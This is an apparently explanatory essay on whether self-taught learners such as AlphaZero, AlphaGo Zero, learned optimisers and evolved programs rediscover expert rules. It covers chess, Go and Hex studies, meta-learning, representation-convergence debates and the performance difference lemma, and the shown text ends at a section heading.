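### Openings in training and in human history

AlphaZero's opening moves changed in the same period. For about the first 25,000 steps, the network's policy spread probability almost evenly over White's 20 possible first moves. It then quickly shifted towards the two most popular human choices, moving the king's pawn two squares (1. e4) or the queen's pawn two squares (1. d4). Within about 10,000 steps, or 1% of the training, 1. e4 went from one option among many to an established choice.

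Black's replies to 1. e4 show the same jump. Four standard pawn moves, to c5, c6, e5 and e6, began with 20% of the probability, an equal share for four of the 20 legal moves. By 60,000 steps they had 80%. McGrath and colleagues think the network first had to learn roughly what the pieces are worth before it could recognise the advantage a good opening leads to. They add that the exact timing depends on their training settings, such as how often the program that plays the games receives the latest network.

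To compare this with human history, the team measured how varied the first moves were. The measure is entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where each *p* is the probability of one move. Twenty equally likely moves have an entropy of log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits, and a player who always makes the same move has an entropy of zero. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy converts it into a number of equally likely moves, which is easier to picture.

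| | Entropy of White's first move | Equivalent number of equally likely moves |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, before training | 4.32 bits | 20 |
| AlphaZero, after a million steps (three runs) | 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits | about 7 to 8 |
| Recorded human games, 1400–1800 | 0.33 bits | about 1.3 |
| Top human games, end of the 20th century | 1.87 bits | about 3.7 |

AlphaZero narrowed its choice of opening moves during training. The earliest recorded human players, by contrast, opened with 1. e4 almost every time, and later generations gradually added alternatives. So AlphaZero did not retrace the history of human chess, even though it ended up with many of the same openings.

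The final figures are harder to compare than the trends. The earliest human figure rests on only 135 games. AlphaZero's training games include deliberate random noise, which keeps some probability on poor moves. The human figures also combine the habits of many players, whereas AlphaZero's come from a single network. The trends run in opposite directions partly because they start from different points. AlphaZero's policy begins with all 20 moves equally likely, so it can only become less varied.

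### The same position, two different answers

Retraining AlphaZero from a different random start can change its opening play. The clearest example is the Ruy Lopez, an opening in which White brings a bishop to b5 on the third move. Black's two main replies are the traditional pawn move to a6, which attacks the bishop, and the Berlin Defence, which brings a knight to f6. Experts long thought the Berlin slightly worse for Black, until Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the AlphaZero study, championed it at the top level and it became fashionable.

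McGrath and colleagues compared four training runs after a million steps each:

| Training run | Knight to f6 (Berlin) | Pawn to a6 | Bishop to c5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.5% | 89.2% | 0.7% |
| Second | 92.8% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Third | 88.9% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| Fourth | 7.7% | 85.8% | 1.3% |

Two runs strongly favour the traditional move and two strongly favour the Berlin. A single run would therefore not have justified claiming that AlphaZero had confirmed or refuted centuries of human preference. The team sees no major theoretical difference between the two replies, so a small accident early in training may be enough to determine which one a network prefers.

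Positions where two moves are about equally good matter for every agreement rate between a learner and experts. The learner's choice there is weak evidence of whether the experts are right, however confident the learner looks. Training the network more than once is an easy way to find these positions, given enough compute.

### A world champion reviews the checkpoints

Before he saw the probe results, Kramnik also reviewed 100 games between each of three pairs of checkpoints. He compared the networks at 16,000 and 32,000 steps, at 32,000 and 64,000, and at 64,000 and 128,000.

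In his view, the network at 16,000 steps evaluated material only crudely and lost games through bad exchanges. At 32,000 steps it evaluated material well. At 64,000 steps it was better at king safety and at evaluating attacks in which one side gives up pieces. By 128,000 steps it could predict more accurately which attacks would work, so it sometimes accepted a sacrifice, defended, and won with the extra material.

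Kramnik's account agrees with the fitted weights, in which material also came before king safety. This agreement is useful because he judged whole games, while the weights came from single positions. His account is still one expert's reading of a few hundred games.

Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics, meaning short forcing sequences, before it learned quieter positional play. To check this, the team had pairs of checkpoints play each other, with 1,000 games from ten tactical openings and 1,000 from ten quiet ones for each pair. The network at 64,000 training steps beat the one at 32,000 by an estimated 365 Elo points in the tactical openings and 343 in the quiet ones. Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, the estimated gains were 152 points in the tactical openings and 123 in the quiet ones.

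McGrath and colleagues call this evidence circumstantial, and it is rather weak. The first difference, 22 points, could easily be due to chance with this many games. If AlphaZero had learned its tactics first, one might expect the tactical gains to shrink later relative to positional ones, but they did not. The results fit better with tactics improving somewhat faster throughout.

### AlphaGo Zero and the corner sequences

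Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory. Over the centuries they have worked out many joseki, standard sequences of moves in the corners that experts consider fair to both sides. Joseki are a convenient test of convergence because a program can search millions of games for an exact sequence of moves.

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero from random play for about three days and 4.9 million games. They recorded when five professional joseki (standard corner sequences) first appeared in its games, and which corner sequence it played most often at each stage. After 10 hours, the most common was a weak move. After 47 hours, it was the 3-3 invasion, a sequence also common in professional play, in which a player places a stone deep inside the opponent's corner. Later, AlphaGo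 Zero played a new variation most often.

The sequences AlphaGo Zero favoured are better evidence of resemblance than the first appearances of known sequences. The program played 25,000 games in each round of training, so a known sequence could turn up once without being preferred. AlphaGo Zero favoured the 3-3 invasion at 47 hours but later switched to a new variation, so its resemblance to professionals in this part of the game rose and then fell. A researcher who checked only at the end would have found a departure from human practice and missed the earlier convergence.

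Silver and colleagues also describe whole games. After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero captured stones greedily, like a beginner. By 19 hours, its play showed the basics of territory, influence and keeping groups of stones alive. The game they chose from 70 hours involved several battles at once and ended in a half-point win. These are single games chosen as illustrations, so they give only an impression of the progress.

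### Predicting professional moves

Silver and colleagues counted how often a network's most probable move matched the one a professional had played. They compared AlphaGo Zero with a network of the same design trained to imitate human games, mostly to find out how much self-play added. The imitation network learned from games played by amateurs on an online server, while the test games came from professionals.

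| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting who won |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play, three days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play, larger network, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The imitator predicted professional moves better, yet AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. Silver and colleagues concluded that AlphaGo Zero "may be learning a strategy that is qualitatively different to human play". (They also write that the imitator was better at predicting who won the professional games, but the errors in their own table favour the self-taught networks.)

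The two networks differ by only about five percentage points in move prediction, and even the one trained to predict professionals' moves matched them little more than half the time. By that standard, AlphaGo Zero's 49% is quite high for a program that had never seen a human game. But the figure covers all positions, including those with one obvious move, so it doesn't show whether the networks differ mainly on hard decisions or on choices between equally good moves. The comparison does show that a network can be better at predicting expert moves and still be the weaker player.

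*ELF OpenGo* (2019), an open reimplementation of AlphaZero for Go, tracks the same measure over time in more detail. It compares its network's choices with moves from 1,000 professional games played between 2011 and 2015. The match rate climbed quickly to about 46% and levelled off after 125,000 of the 1.5 million training steps, but the network kept getting stronger long afterwards. It drew level with an earlier version of the program at about a million steps and was winning 60% of games against it by the end. That earlier version had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players.

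Even if the match rate is stable, the network might have dropped some moves that professionals play and picked up an equal number of others. To find out, a researcher would have to record which positions the network and the professionals agree on at each checkpoint, as well as how many.

The match rates also settled at different levels for different stages of the game. *ELF OpenGo* attributes this to players having more reasonable choices in the opening than later. The network learned the first 60 moves slightly more slowly than the rest, apparently because of an early training problem. The lag is therefore only weak evidence that knowledge spreads backwards from the end of the game, where the rules decide the winner.

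Human play also changes over time. Facebook AI Research (2019), which built ELF OpenGo, used the program to analyse 87,000 professional games from 1700 to 2018. The professionals' agreement with it tended to increase over time and jumped in 2016, the year AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. The company suggests that strong programs helped professionals improve, but notes that there could be other reasons. In either case, the same network would probably look more human when compared with games from 2018 than with games from 2010, and some of that resemblance might come from people copying machines.

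### Why ladders came late

A ladder is a sequence in which one player chases the other's stones diagonally across the board, threatening to capture them at every step. Whether the chase works often depends on a stone far away in its path. Human beginners learn ladders after a few examples, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training, which surprised Silver and colleagues.

The ELF OpenGo team collected 100 ladder positions and tested the network on them throughout training. Its performance went up and down, and it still made mistakes near the end. Quadrupling the search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations per move helped but did not eliminate the mistakes.

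*ELF OpenGo*, a paper from Facebook AI Research, uses probabilities to explain why ladders are hard for AlphaZero. A person who recognises a ladder knows that every move in it is forced, and can follow it 30 moves ahead. AlphaZero's search has to pick the right move at each step. If the network gave each correct move a probability of 0.95, the whole 30-move sequence would have a probability of 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. The paper also suggests that this kind of network may be badly suited to patterns that stretch across the board, and may memorise particular ladders instead of learning the general rule.

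Ladders were still a standard example of the weaknesses of programs trained this way years later. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) lists them alongside the vulnerability of KataGo, a leading open Go program, to specially trained opponents.

Machines need not learn expert rules in the same order as people. AlphaZero learned about material early, as people do, but ladders, which are easy for people, are hard for these networks. When a machine learns a rule late or not at all, the reason may be the machine's design rather than a flaw in the rule. The experts were right about ladders, and the network played worse because it hadn't learned them.

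### Using a concept before encoding it

The chess probes did not show whether AlphaZero uses the concepts it encodes. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) tested both encoding and use in Hex, a game in which two players fill hexagonal cells to connect opposite sides of the board. They studied an AlphaZero-style program on a 9-by-9 board at 21 checkpoints.

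One of their nine concepts is the bridge, a pair of stones with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of the cells, the player fills the other and connects the stones. They tested whether the network encoded bridges by fitting linear probes to 2,500 boards, with scrambled boards as a control. To test whether the program could use bridges, they built 100 positions in which the opponent attacks a bridge and the program has to complete it or lose. They did the same for other patterns that connect stones.

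By the end of training, the program encoded the connecting patterns and could use all of them to win. Its behaviour improved about halfway through training, before the probes' accuracy began to rise. The program also passed the tests with search before its network could pass them alone. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search finds a concept before the network learns it. This is expected, because AlphaZero's training uses the search results as the network's targets.

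The order is not quite so clear, however. The correct move's score had started to rise relative to the alternatives before the program could pass the tests, so some useful information was present earlier. The team also counted a 5% improvement as the start of learning in both kinds of test, and a probe may just be slower to register a change. They did not alter the network's activations to check whether its use of a concept depends on what the probe detects.

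AlphaZero never fully learned the expert rule against filling dead cells, which are empty cells that cannot affect the result, whoever fills them. At the end of training, it still filled them in about a quarter of the tests. Lovering and colleagues point out that AlphaZero has no reason to avoid a wasted move if the outcome stays the same. Its training rewards winning, and a player who is certain to win can waste a move and still win. The rule helps people play neatly and save their attention, but AlphaZero's training doesn't reward either.

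A similar gap appears in four-in-a-row, a game that psychologists use to study human planning. Lin et al. (2024), in *Limitations in Planning Ability in AlphaZero*, found that an AlphaZero program played well but failed 93% of the puzzles they gave it. It also lacked some important features that people use to judge positions. Adding a value function based on human thinking to the program's outputs improved its accuracy on the puzzles by 15%. The missing human features were useful here, at least for solving puzzles, but their absence was not apparent from the program's good results in whole games.

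### Which concepts, positions and training runs?

Probes can find only the concepts on the researchers' list, which had 209 entries in the chess study. McGrath and colleagues made a first attempt to look beyond the list by compressing each layer's activations into 36 patterns without using human labels. Some patterns made sense, including one that seemed to count how many enemy pieces could move to each square. But most of those in the later layers remained unexplained, so much of what AlphaZero computes may lie outside the list.

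*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) goes further by using AlphaZero's training history to select complex positions and extracting concepts from them without choosing the concepts beforehand. It also reports that AlphaZero's games contain features absent from human games. A system can therefore score highly on human concepts and still have many non-human ones.

Lists of human concepts are still common because they are easy to compute and compare. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) follows the same 93 Stockfish concepts through the layers of another chess network and finds that most of them change little between layers 6 and 10. *Playing Dumb* (2026) applies a list of 172 yes-or-no concepts to Maia-2, a network that predicts how people of different strengths will play. The paper keeps the network fixed and varies the skill level it simulates, so it compares levels of play,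 whereas McGrath and colleagues compared stages of learning.

The choice of positions also matters. McGrath and colleagues tested AlphaZero on positions from human games, which kept the comparison between checkpoints fair but favoured situations that people tend to reach. Human concepts may describe those situations unusually well. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) gives some reason for concern. It examines a different network that plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level but struggles at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares, which suggests that skill on familiar positions can be narrower than it seems. Repeating the probes on positions from AlphaZero's own games would be an obvious check.

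It is also unclear how far the timings generalise. The probing results come from two training runs and the Ruy Lopez comparison from four, all with settings chosen to produce the strongest player. Many chess concepts began to appear after about 3% of AlphaZero's training, whereas the Hex program started to pass its tests only halfway through. *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (2022) trained agents on miniature boards and found that concepts emerged at different times on a 4-by-5 board and a 6-by-6 one. Concepts reached a plateau in the agent on the smaller board, while the agent on the larger board kept developing them even after it had found a way to win.

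Finally, McGrath and colleagues did not intervene on the network to test whether it uses the concepts they detected. They explain that this is difficult in chess because changing one concept in a position can also change another. Suppose an enemy piece can capture a queen that is shielding its king from attack. Moving the queen out of danger would put the king in check. Changing the activations directly avoids this problem but may put the network in a state that no real position produces, and its output might then mean very little.

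## Why independent learners often arrive at expert rules

AlphaZero taught itself piece values close to those in beginners' books. The natural explanation is that the game itself makes a rook more useful than a bishop, so anyone who gets good at chess will find this out. The general argument has three premises:

1. The structure of a task makes some features and rules useful to any competent solver with similar limits.
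2. Experts have found some of these features and rules.
3. Training under the same pressures leads a learner to them as well.

If all three are true, a learner that has never seen the experts' rules should still end up with some of them. It may miss many others, and the rules it shares with experts may not be the best available.

A rival explanation is that the learner inherited human knowledge through its training data or its design, in which case the agreement is not independent. Experiments outside board games help separate the two explanations, because researchers can change the task and see whether the rule still appears.

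### Simple rules for choosing between two options

Suppose you are choosing between two flats. Flat A is cheaper, and price matters most to you, but flat B is larger and closer to work. If you decide by the most important feature alone, you take flat A. Psychologists call this one-reason decision-making. If you instead count the points in favour of each flat, a rule called equal weighting, you take flat B. Both rules ignore information that a careful statistician would use.

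The simple rules people have found work surprisingly well in at least some areas. *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference* (Binz, Gershman and colleagues, 2022) describes a 1999 comparison on 20 real-world problems. A one-reason rule did as well on average as logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives every feature its own weight. When later researchers scored the methods only on new cases, the simple rule beat its competitors. It has fewer numbers to estimate, so a small or noisy sample is less likely to distort its predictions.

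Binz and colleagues tested whether a learner would discover these rules by itself. They trained a neural network with a memory on a long series of made-up tasks. In each task, the network made ten choices between two options with four features, and it received the right answer after every choice. The importance of the features stayed fixed within a task but changed between tasks. This is meta-learning, or learning to learn, because the network gets better at picking up new tasks.

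One version of the network was trained for accuracy alone. The other minimised

prediction error + *β* × description length,

where the description length is roughly the number of bits needed to specify the network, and *β* is the price of each bit. To see which rule a network had arrived at, they measured how unequal its feature weights were, using the Gini coefficient that economists apply to incomes. With four features, the equal weights (1, 1, 1, 1) score 0 and the one-reason weights (1, 0, 0, 0) score 0.75, the maximum.

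When the features were ranked by importance, the network with the complexity penalty relied on the top one. When every feature was guaranteed to be an advantage but the ranking wasn't given, it weighted them about equally. With neither kind of information, it used varied weights and matched neither heuristic. The network without the penalty only leaned towards the heuristics at the start of a task, and often moved to more complicated weights as evidence came in. The phrase "with similar limits" is therefore essential to the first premise, because a learner with more resources may not need a rule that suits people.

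The same conditions predicted people's choices when students guessed which of two aliens would win a sports contest. One-reason decision-making best described 23 of the 28 students who saw ranked features, and equal weighting best described all 24 who knew that higher values were better. Without either hint, many students performed near chance with four features, so the experimenters cut the number to two. The penalised network then described 22 of 27 students better than either heuristic did.

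The designers helped the network by requiring it to express its strategy as a weighted sum of features, since both heuristics are special cases of such a sum. This makes it less surprising that the network could find them, but doesn't explain why it found different ones in different environments.

*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) questions whether limited computation is responsible, arguing mathematically that simple rules can be best even when computation is unlimited. If a decision-maker is very unsure how reliable its information is, each cue beyond a certain number makes the decision worse. This is compatible with the account in Binz and colleagues, and it would mean that even a learner with enormous computing power should sometimes settle on a simple rule.

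*Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) draws its training tasks from language models rather than hand-made distributions. These tasks may be more realistic, but language models are trained on human text, so if the resulting learner chooses as people do, some of the similarity could come from that text.

### When the expert rule is the best possible one

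It is easiest to see why training would lead to an expert rule when mathematicians have proved the rule optimal. Bayes-optimal agents follow such a rule. They start with a probability for each way the world might be, update these after each observation, and choose whatever gives the best expected result. If a coin's probability of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, then after *h* heads in *n* tosses, the Bayes-optimal probability of heads on the next toss is (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After two heads and a tail, that is 3/5.

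In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues trained networks with memory on 14 tasks whose optimal solutions the team could compute. In ten tasks, the network predicted the next observation in a sequence. In the other four, it chose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts, so it had to weigh playing the better-looking machine against learning more about the other. The team gave the networks no Bayesian formula and rewarded only good predictions or high winnings.

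The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents. Ten training runs differed from one another early on and then converged on the optimal behaviour.

The match was looser inside the networks. Mikulik and colleagues tested whether the network and the optimal agent could simulate each other, by translating one agent's memory states into the other's and checking whether the outputs were still right. Translating the network's states into the optimal agent's worked well, but the reverse often did not, probably because the network stores more than it needs. For a coin, the best prediction is the same after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, so the optimal agent stores only the counts, while the network may also store the order.

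In the slot-machine tasks, the memory states of untrained networks, used as a control, were also easy to match to the optimal agent's, probably because a random network with enough memory gives almost every history its own state. Matching states were therefore weak evidence of similarity to the optimal agent unless the outputs matched too.

This strongly supports the third premise, but in a favourable case. The score was designed so that no agent could beat the Bayes-optimal one on average. If the network is large enough and training finds the best solution, it must behave Bayes-optimally. Mikulik and colleagues warn that one or both conditions may fail in more complex tasks. Most expert heuristics also have not been proven optimal, so a learner is not guaranteed to reach them.

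A learner must also face the same pressures as the expert to arrive at the same rules. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) changed the training procedure and obtained agents that, like people, were sensitive to risk and to situations they knew little about. An expert who plays safe and a learner that maximises average winnings may disagree simply because their goals differ.

### Taking learned optimisers apart

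Machine learning has its own expert rules. To train a neural network, engineers usually compute the gradient, which shows how the error would change if each adjustable number increased slightly. They then move each number a small step in the direction that reduces the error. The learning rate is the size of that step relative to the gradient.

Over the decades, experts have added refinements to this procedure. Momentum keeps a running total of past gradients,

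*v* ← *βv* + *g*,

where *g* is the latest gradient and *β* determines how long old ones count. With *β* = 0.9 and a constant gradient of 1, *v* goes 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on towards 10, so steady progress in one direction speeds up. Gradient clipping limits the effect of very large gradients. A learning-rate schedule changes the step size over time, often with a short warm-up followed by a decline. Adaptive methods such as RMSProp reduce the learning rate for a number whose recent gradients have been large.

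In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* (2020), Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues trained neural networks to do this job instead. Each learned optimiser received only the gradient and chose the step. They trained one on each of four problems: fitting random linear equations, finding the bottom of a curved valley, training a small network to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points, and training a larger one to recognise handwritten digits. All four achieved a lower average error over the run than momentum, RMSProp and the popular adaptive method Adam, even though the team had tuned each of these three methods using 2,500 combinations of settings.

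Then they examined how the learned optimisers worked.

| Expert technique | What the learned optimisers did |
|---|---|
| Momentum | Used it on all four problems, with several values of *β* at once on the digits |
| Gradient clipping | Used a gradual version in the curved valley, but hardly any on the linear equations |
| Learning-rate schedule | Used a clear warm-up and decline on the linear equations and the digits only |
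| Adaptive learning rate | Reduced the rate after large gradients, by a different mechanism from RMSProp |

The pattern fits the first premise quite well. Clipping makes sense in the curved valley because an unlucky step can land on a steep slope with a very large gradient. The linear problems have no such slopes, and the learned optimiser mostly left their gradients unchanged.

The team examined a learned optimiser for the linear equations before it had finished training. It behaved almost exactly like momentum, and its *β* and learning rate matched the best values, which can be derived mathematically. With more training, it began to outperform momentum.

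The researchers' method partly explains why they found momentum. They approximated each optimiser by a linear system near a point where its memory settles, and such a system can always be written as a collection of momentum updates. But the approximation alone would not make a single update dominate, or give that update the best possible settings, so those findings are much better evidence that the optimisers learned momentum.

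They also found two behaviours they were not looking for. On the digits, the learned optimiser's step grew with the gradient up to a point and then shrank for larger gradients. This happened in several training runs, but they could not identify any benefit. The same optimiser used lower learning rates for some types of adjustable number than for others, though they caution that this is only a correlation. They say they lack a complete account of how the mechanisms fit together, so the familiar techniques may explain most of the learned optimisers' advantage or only some of it.

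The learned optimisers were designed to handle each adjustable number separately, using only that number's gradient. They could not have found methods that use the relationships between numbers, which some expert-written optimisers do. The learned and expert rules were similar partly because both came from the same narrow family.

### Evolving a learning algorithm from arithmetic

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to remove more of the designers' influence by searching for whole learning algorithms. Each candidate was a program with three parts, which set up its memory, made predictions and learned from each example. The programs could use 65 operations taught by the end of high school, such as multiplication and sine. The team deliberately left out derivatives and anything specific to machine learning.

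The search imitated evolution, starting with a population of empty programs. At each step it picked a few programs at random, copied the best one, made a random change to the copy and deleted the oldest program in the population. Good programs are extremely rare among the possible programs. Even when the team restricted the operations and the program length, only about one random program in 10 million fit a straight-line relationship better than a standard method did.

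In one experiment, evolving programs arrived at a general learning rule only when they had to solve many tasks. Small neural networks with random weights generated the data. When a single network generated all of it, evolution produced a program that copied the network's form and had its weights written in. With 100 different networks, fixed weights no longer worked because each network needed different ones. Evolution then found backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients in a neural network, and used it to learn the weights.

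Real and colleagues made this rediscovery much easier by allowing only the operations that a two-layer neural network needs, fixing the program's length to that of a known solution, and using data that a neural network had produced. They acknowledge that these choices favour known algorithms.

They therefore ran another search with a much wider choice of operations, free program lengths and small photographs to classify. In 13 of 20 runs, the evolved program beat a simple hand-designed neural network on new tasks. The best evolved program reached 84.1% accuracy on the final test, against 82.2% for the hand-designed network. This program added noise to its inputs, rescaled its gradients to a fixed length and combined the weights from many stages of training. Experts were already using versions of all three techniques. The team removed them one at a time to confirm that each helped.

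Starting from basic arithmetic reduces the human knowledge in the design, but someone still has to decide what a program can look like. Here, programs processed one example at a time and had no loops, so the search could not easily find techniques that work on batches of examples, or programs that build very deep networks.

The best evidence in the paper comes from a different set of experiments, which started from a working neural network and changed the task. A declining learning rate evolved in 30 of 30 runs when programs had only 10 passes through 800 examples, but in 3 of 30 when they had 100 passes. Both conditions used the same operations and starting program, so these can't explain the difference, and the declining rate evolved because it was useful when training was short.

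In another comparison, the team found a rule it could not explain. The evolved program calculated its learning rate from the average of its weights in 24 of 30 runs with ten classes of image and in none of the 30 control runs. Because the test works for unfamiliar rules as well as familiar ones, it is a good answer to the worry that researchers only find the human concepts they look for.

### Do all good learners form the same concepts?

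Two general hypotheses extend the first and third premises far beyond particular techniques. The researcher John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that many different minds and machines will learn to use similar abstractions, meaning short summaries that keep the information relevant for prediction. For example, the temperature of a room is enough to predict whether a person will feel cold, so nobody needs the position of every molecule. Any system that has to make such predictions would benefit from tracking temperature.

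Wentworth has also tried to make this precise with a mathematical account based on information that is repeated in many places. In *Natural Abstractions*, Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan set out proofs of several of the theoretical results but criticise the programme's progress and methods. Another essay, *Abstractions are not Natural*, challenges the idea that the abstractions are natural. Much of this disagreement is about how far a useful summary depends on who is using it. A dog that navigates by smell may have little use for a category based on colour. The hypothesis is most plausible for learners with similar senses and goals, which the convergence argument also requires.

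*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the related claim that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect different networks to learn similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so training on many tasks narrows the options. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best solution. And deep networks tend to learn simple solutions, which narrows the options further.

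They also prove convergence in an idealised world. Suppose a network learns which things tend to occur together, and represents the similarity of *a* and *b* as

log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))],

up to a constant. If two things each appear in 10% of scenes and appear together in 4%, they co-occur four times as often as chance would predict, and the value is ln 4, or about 1.39. If every event has exactly one image and exactly one description, the same numbers hold for images and for text. A vision model and a language model would then learn the same similarities. Real captions leave out a great deal, which breaks this assumption, and Huh and colleagues found that more detailed captions did produce closer agreement.

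Huh and colleagues measured agreement between models by taking pictures with captions and comparing which other items each model placed nearest to a given one. If a vision model and a language model share two of their ten nearest neighbours for an item, the score for that item is 0.2. Language models that predicted text better agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. They leave open whether this is strong agreement with a lot of noise or weak agreement. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks also resembled each other more.

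### The dispute over measurement

Some of the apparent convergence may come from the way researchers measure it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger models can get higher similarity scores even when they have nothing in common. On some measures, wider layers score higher by chance. Researchers also often report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of the other. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the larger models have many more opportunities to match by chance.

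Researchers corrected for chance similarity between models by shuffling the pairings of images and captions, so that a picture of a dog might go with a caption about a bridge, and counting only similarity above the level this produced. After the correction, the growth in similarity with model size largely disappeared for measures of overall structure but remained for nearest neighbours. Larger models were more alike in which items they placed close together, but not in how close they placed them.

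Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the correction may go too far. For one family of language models, the correction turned a trend that rose with model size into one that fell. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, the trend kept its direction after correction. They conclude that whether overall structure converges is still an open question.

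Even the agreement that remains falls well short of shared heuristics, since two chess networks could agree on which positions are similar and still choose different moves. Usama and Chang found that similarity between language models was concentrated in the layers that process the input, before the models settle on an answer, and greatest on hard problems where their reasoning failed. They attribute the similarity that remains after training to shared designs and data. This would be a form of inheritance, since the data come mostly from people.

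Huh and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own hypothesis. Researchers often want systems to perform like people, and most use the same kinds of hardware, so models could become alike even if other good designs exist. They also restrict the hypothesis to systems trained for many tasks, because a system for one narrow task may do best with shortcuts that have little to do with a general model of reality. AlphaZero's chess network is such a system, so its agreement with human players needs an explanation based on chess.

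### Telling rediscovery from inheritance

The best test of why a learner arrived at a rule is to change how useful the rule is while keeping everything else the same. The rule should become rarer when it stops helping if the learner found it because it helps, but should appear about as often if it came from the design or the data. Real and colleagues ran this test on learning-rate schedules, and Binz and colleagues ran a similar one by changing the information the network had about the features.

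Researchers could do the same in chess by training a self-taught program on a variant in which rooks move at most two squares, then estimating its piece values. If the values come from the game, the rook's should fall well below the usual five pawns. A value still near five would have to come from something else.

This test does not fully remove the designers' influence. The available operations may make one useful rule easy to express and an equally useful alternative almost impossible. To check this, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with different architectures or operations. It would also help to state the expected rule in advance, include untrained networks as a control, and look for patterns that recur across runs before naming them.

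It is hardest to tell whether a learner found a rule independently when the learner is a language model, because its training text contains so many expert rules. A model that recommends putting rooks on open files has probably read that advice. Removing every passage that states a rule is difficult, since the same idea can appear in other words or in the annotated games of players who followed it. A newly invented game is a cleaner test, although a model may still carry over advice from similar games. Researchers should test both what the model does in the new game and what it recommends, since the two can differ. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added numbers, for example, did not match how it actually added them.

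## What disagreement with an expert rule can show

A learner that rediscovered only the experts' rules would do exactly as well as the experts, so to do better it has to choose differently somewhere. The performance difference lemma, a result from reinforcement learning (training by reward), shows how those different choices add up to a better or worse outcome.

### From single choices to the final result

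Suppose a task takes *H* decisions, like one player's moves in a chess game against a fixed opponent. Let *V*(*s*) be the expected result of following the expert rule from situation *s* to the end. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the expected result of taking action *a* first and following the expert rule after that. The advantage of the action is the difference,

*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*).

If following the expert rule from some position wins 50% of the time, and making a different move and then following the rule wins 60% of the time, that move has an advantage of 0.10. The move the rule prescribes has an advantage of zero, because making it and then following the rule is the same as following the rule from the start.

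Now imagine a series of hybrid players. Hybrid 0 follows the expert rule throughout. Hybrid 1 leaves the first decision to the learned policy and follows the expert rule for the rest, hybrid 2 leaves the first two to it, and so on up to hybrid *H*, which is simply the learned policy. If *J*(*k*) is the expected result of hybrid *k*, then

*J*(*H*) − *J*(0) = [*J*(1) − *J*(0)] + [*J*(2) − *J*(1)] + … + [*J*(*H*) − *J*(*H* − 1)],

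because everything in between cancels.

Neighbouring hybrids differ in a single decision. Hybrids 4 and 5, for example, both use the learned policy for the first four decisions, so they reach the fifth in the same situations, equally often. Hybrid 4 then follows the expert rule, while hybrid 5 makes the learned choice and follows the expert rule afterwards. The difference between their results is the average advantage of the learned choice at the fifth decision. Adding up all the decisions gives the lemma:

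learned result − expert result = Σ E[*A*(*s*ₖ, *a*ₖ)],

where E means the average, the sum runs over decisions 1 to *H*, and *s*ₖ and *a*ₖ are the situations and actions that occur when the learned policy makes every decision.

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved this for tasks with no fixed end in which later rewards count for less. The version for a fixed number of decisions is now standard, and *Beyond No Regret* (2021) proves it with the same kind of cancellation.

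If the two policies choose alike in a situation, its term is zero, so the learner can gain only where it disagrees with the expert rule. The gain also can't exceed the expected number of disagreements multiplied by the largest advantage. (If the expert rule picks at random between several actions, choosing alike means giving each action the same probability. One matching pick is not enough.)

If a game has 40 decisions and a learner agrees with the expert rule on 95% of them, the learner disagrees twice per game. If the rule wins half the time and each disagreement adds 0.10 to the chance of winning, the learner's chance rises from 0.50 to 0.70, a gain of about 147 Elo points. If one disagreement adds 0.10 and the other subtracts 0.10, the learner gains nothing at the same agreement rate.

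| Agreement | Disagreements per game | Advantage of each | Chance of winning | Elo difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2 | +0.10, +0.10 | 0.70 | +147 |
| 95% | 2 | +0.10, −0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 95% | 2 | −0.10, −0.10 | 0.30 | −147 |
| 99% | 0.4 | +0.50 | 0.70 | +147 |

The last row describes a learner that departs from the expert rule less than once every two games, but turns an even position into a certain win whenever it does. High agreement therefore rules out a large improvement only if each choice matters little. For example, if no choice could be worth more than 0.02, 95% agreement would limit the gain to 0.04, or about 28 Elo points.

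### Whose situations to count

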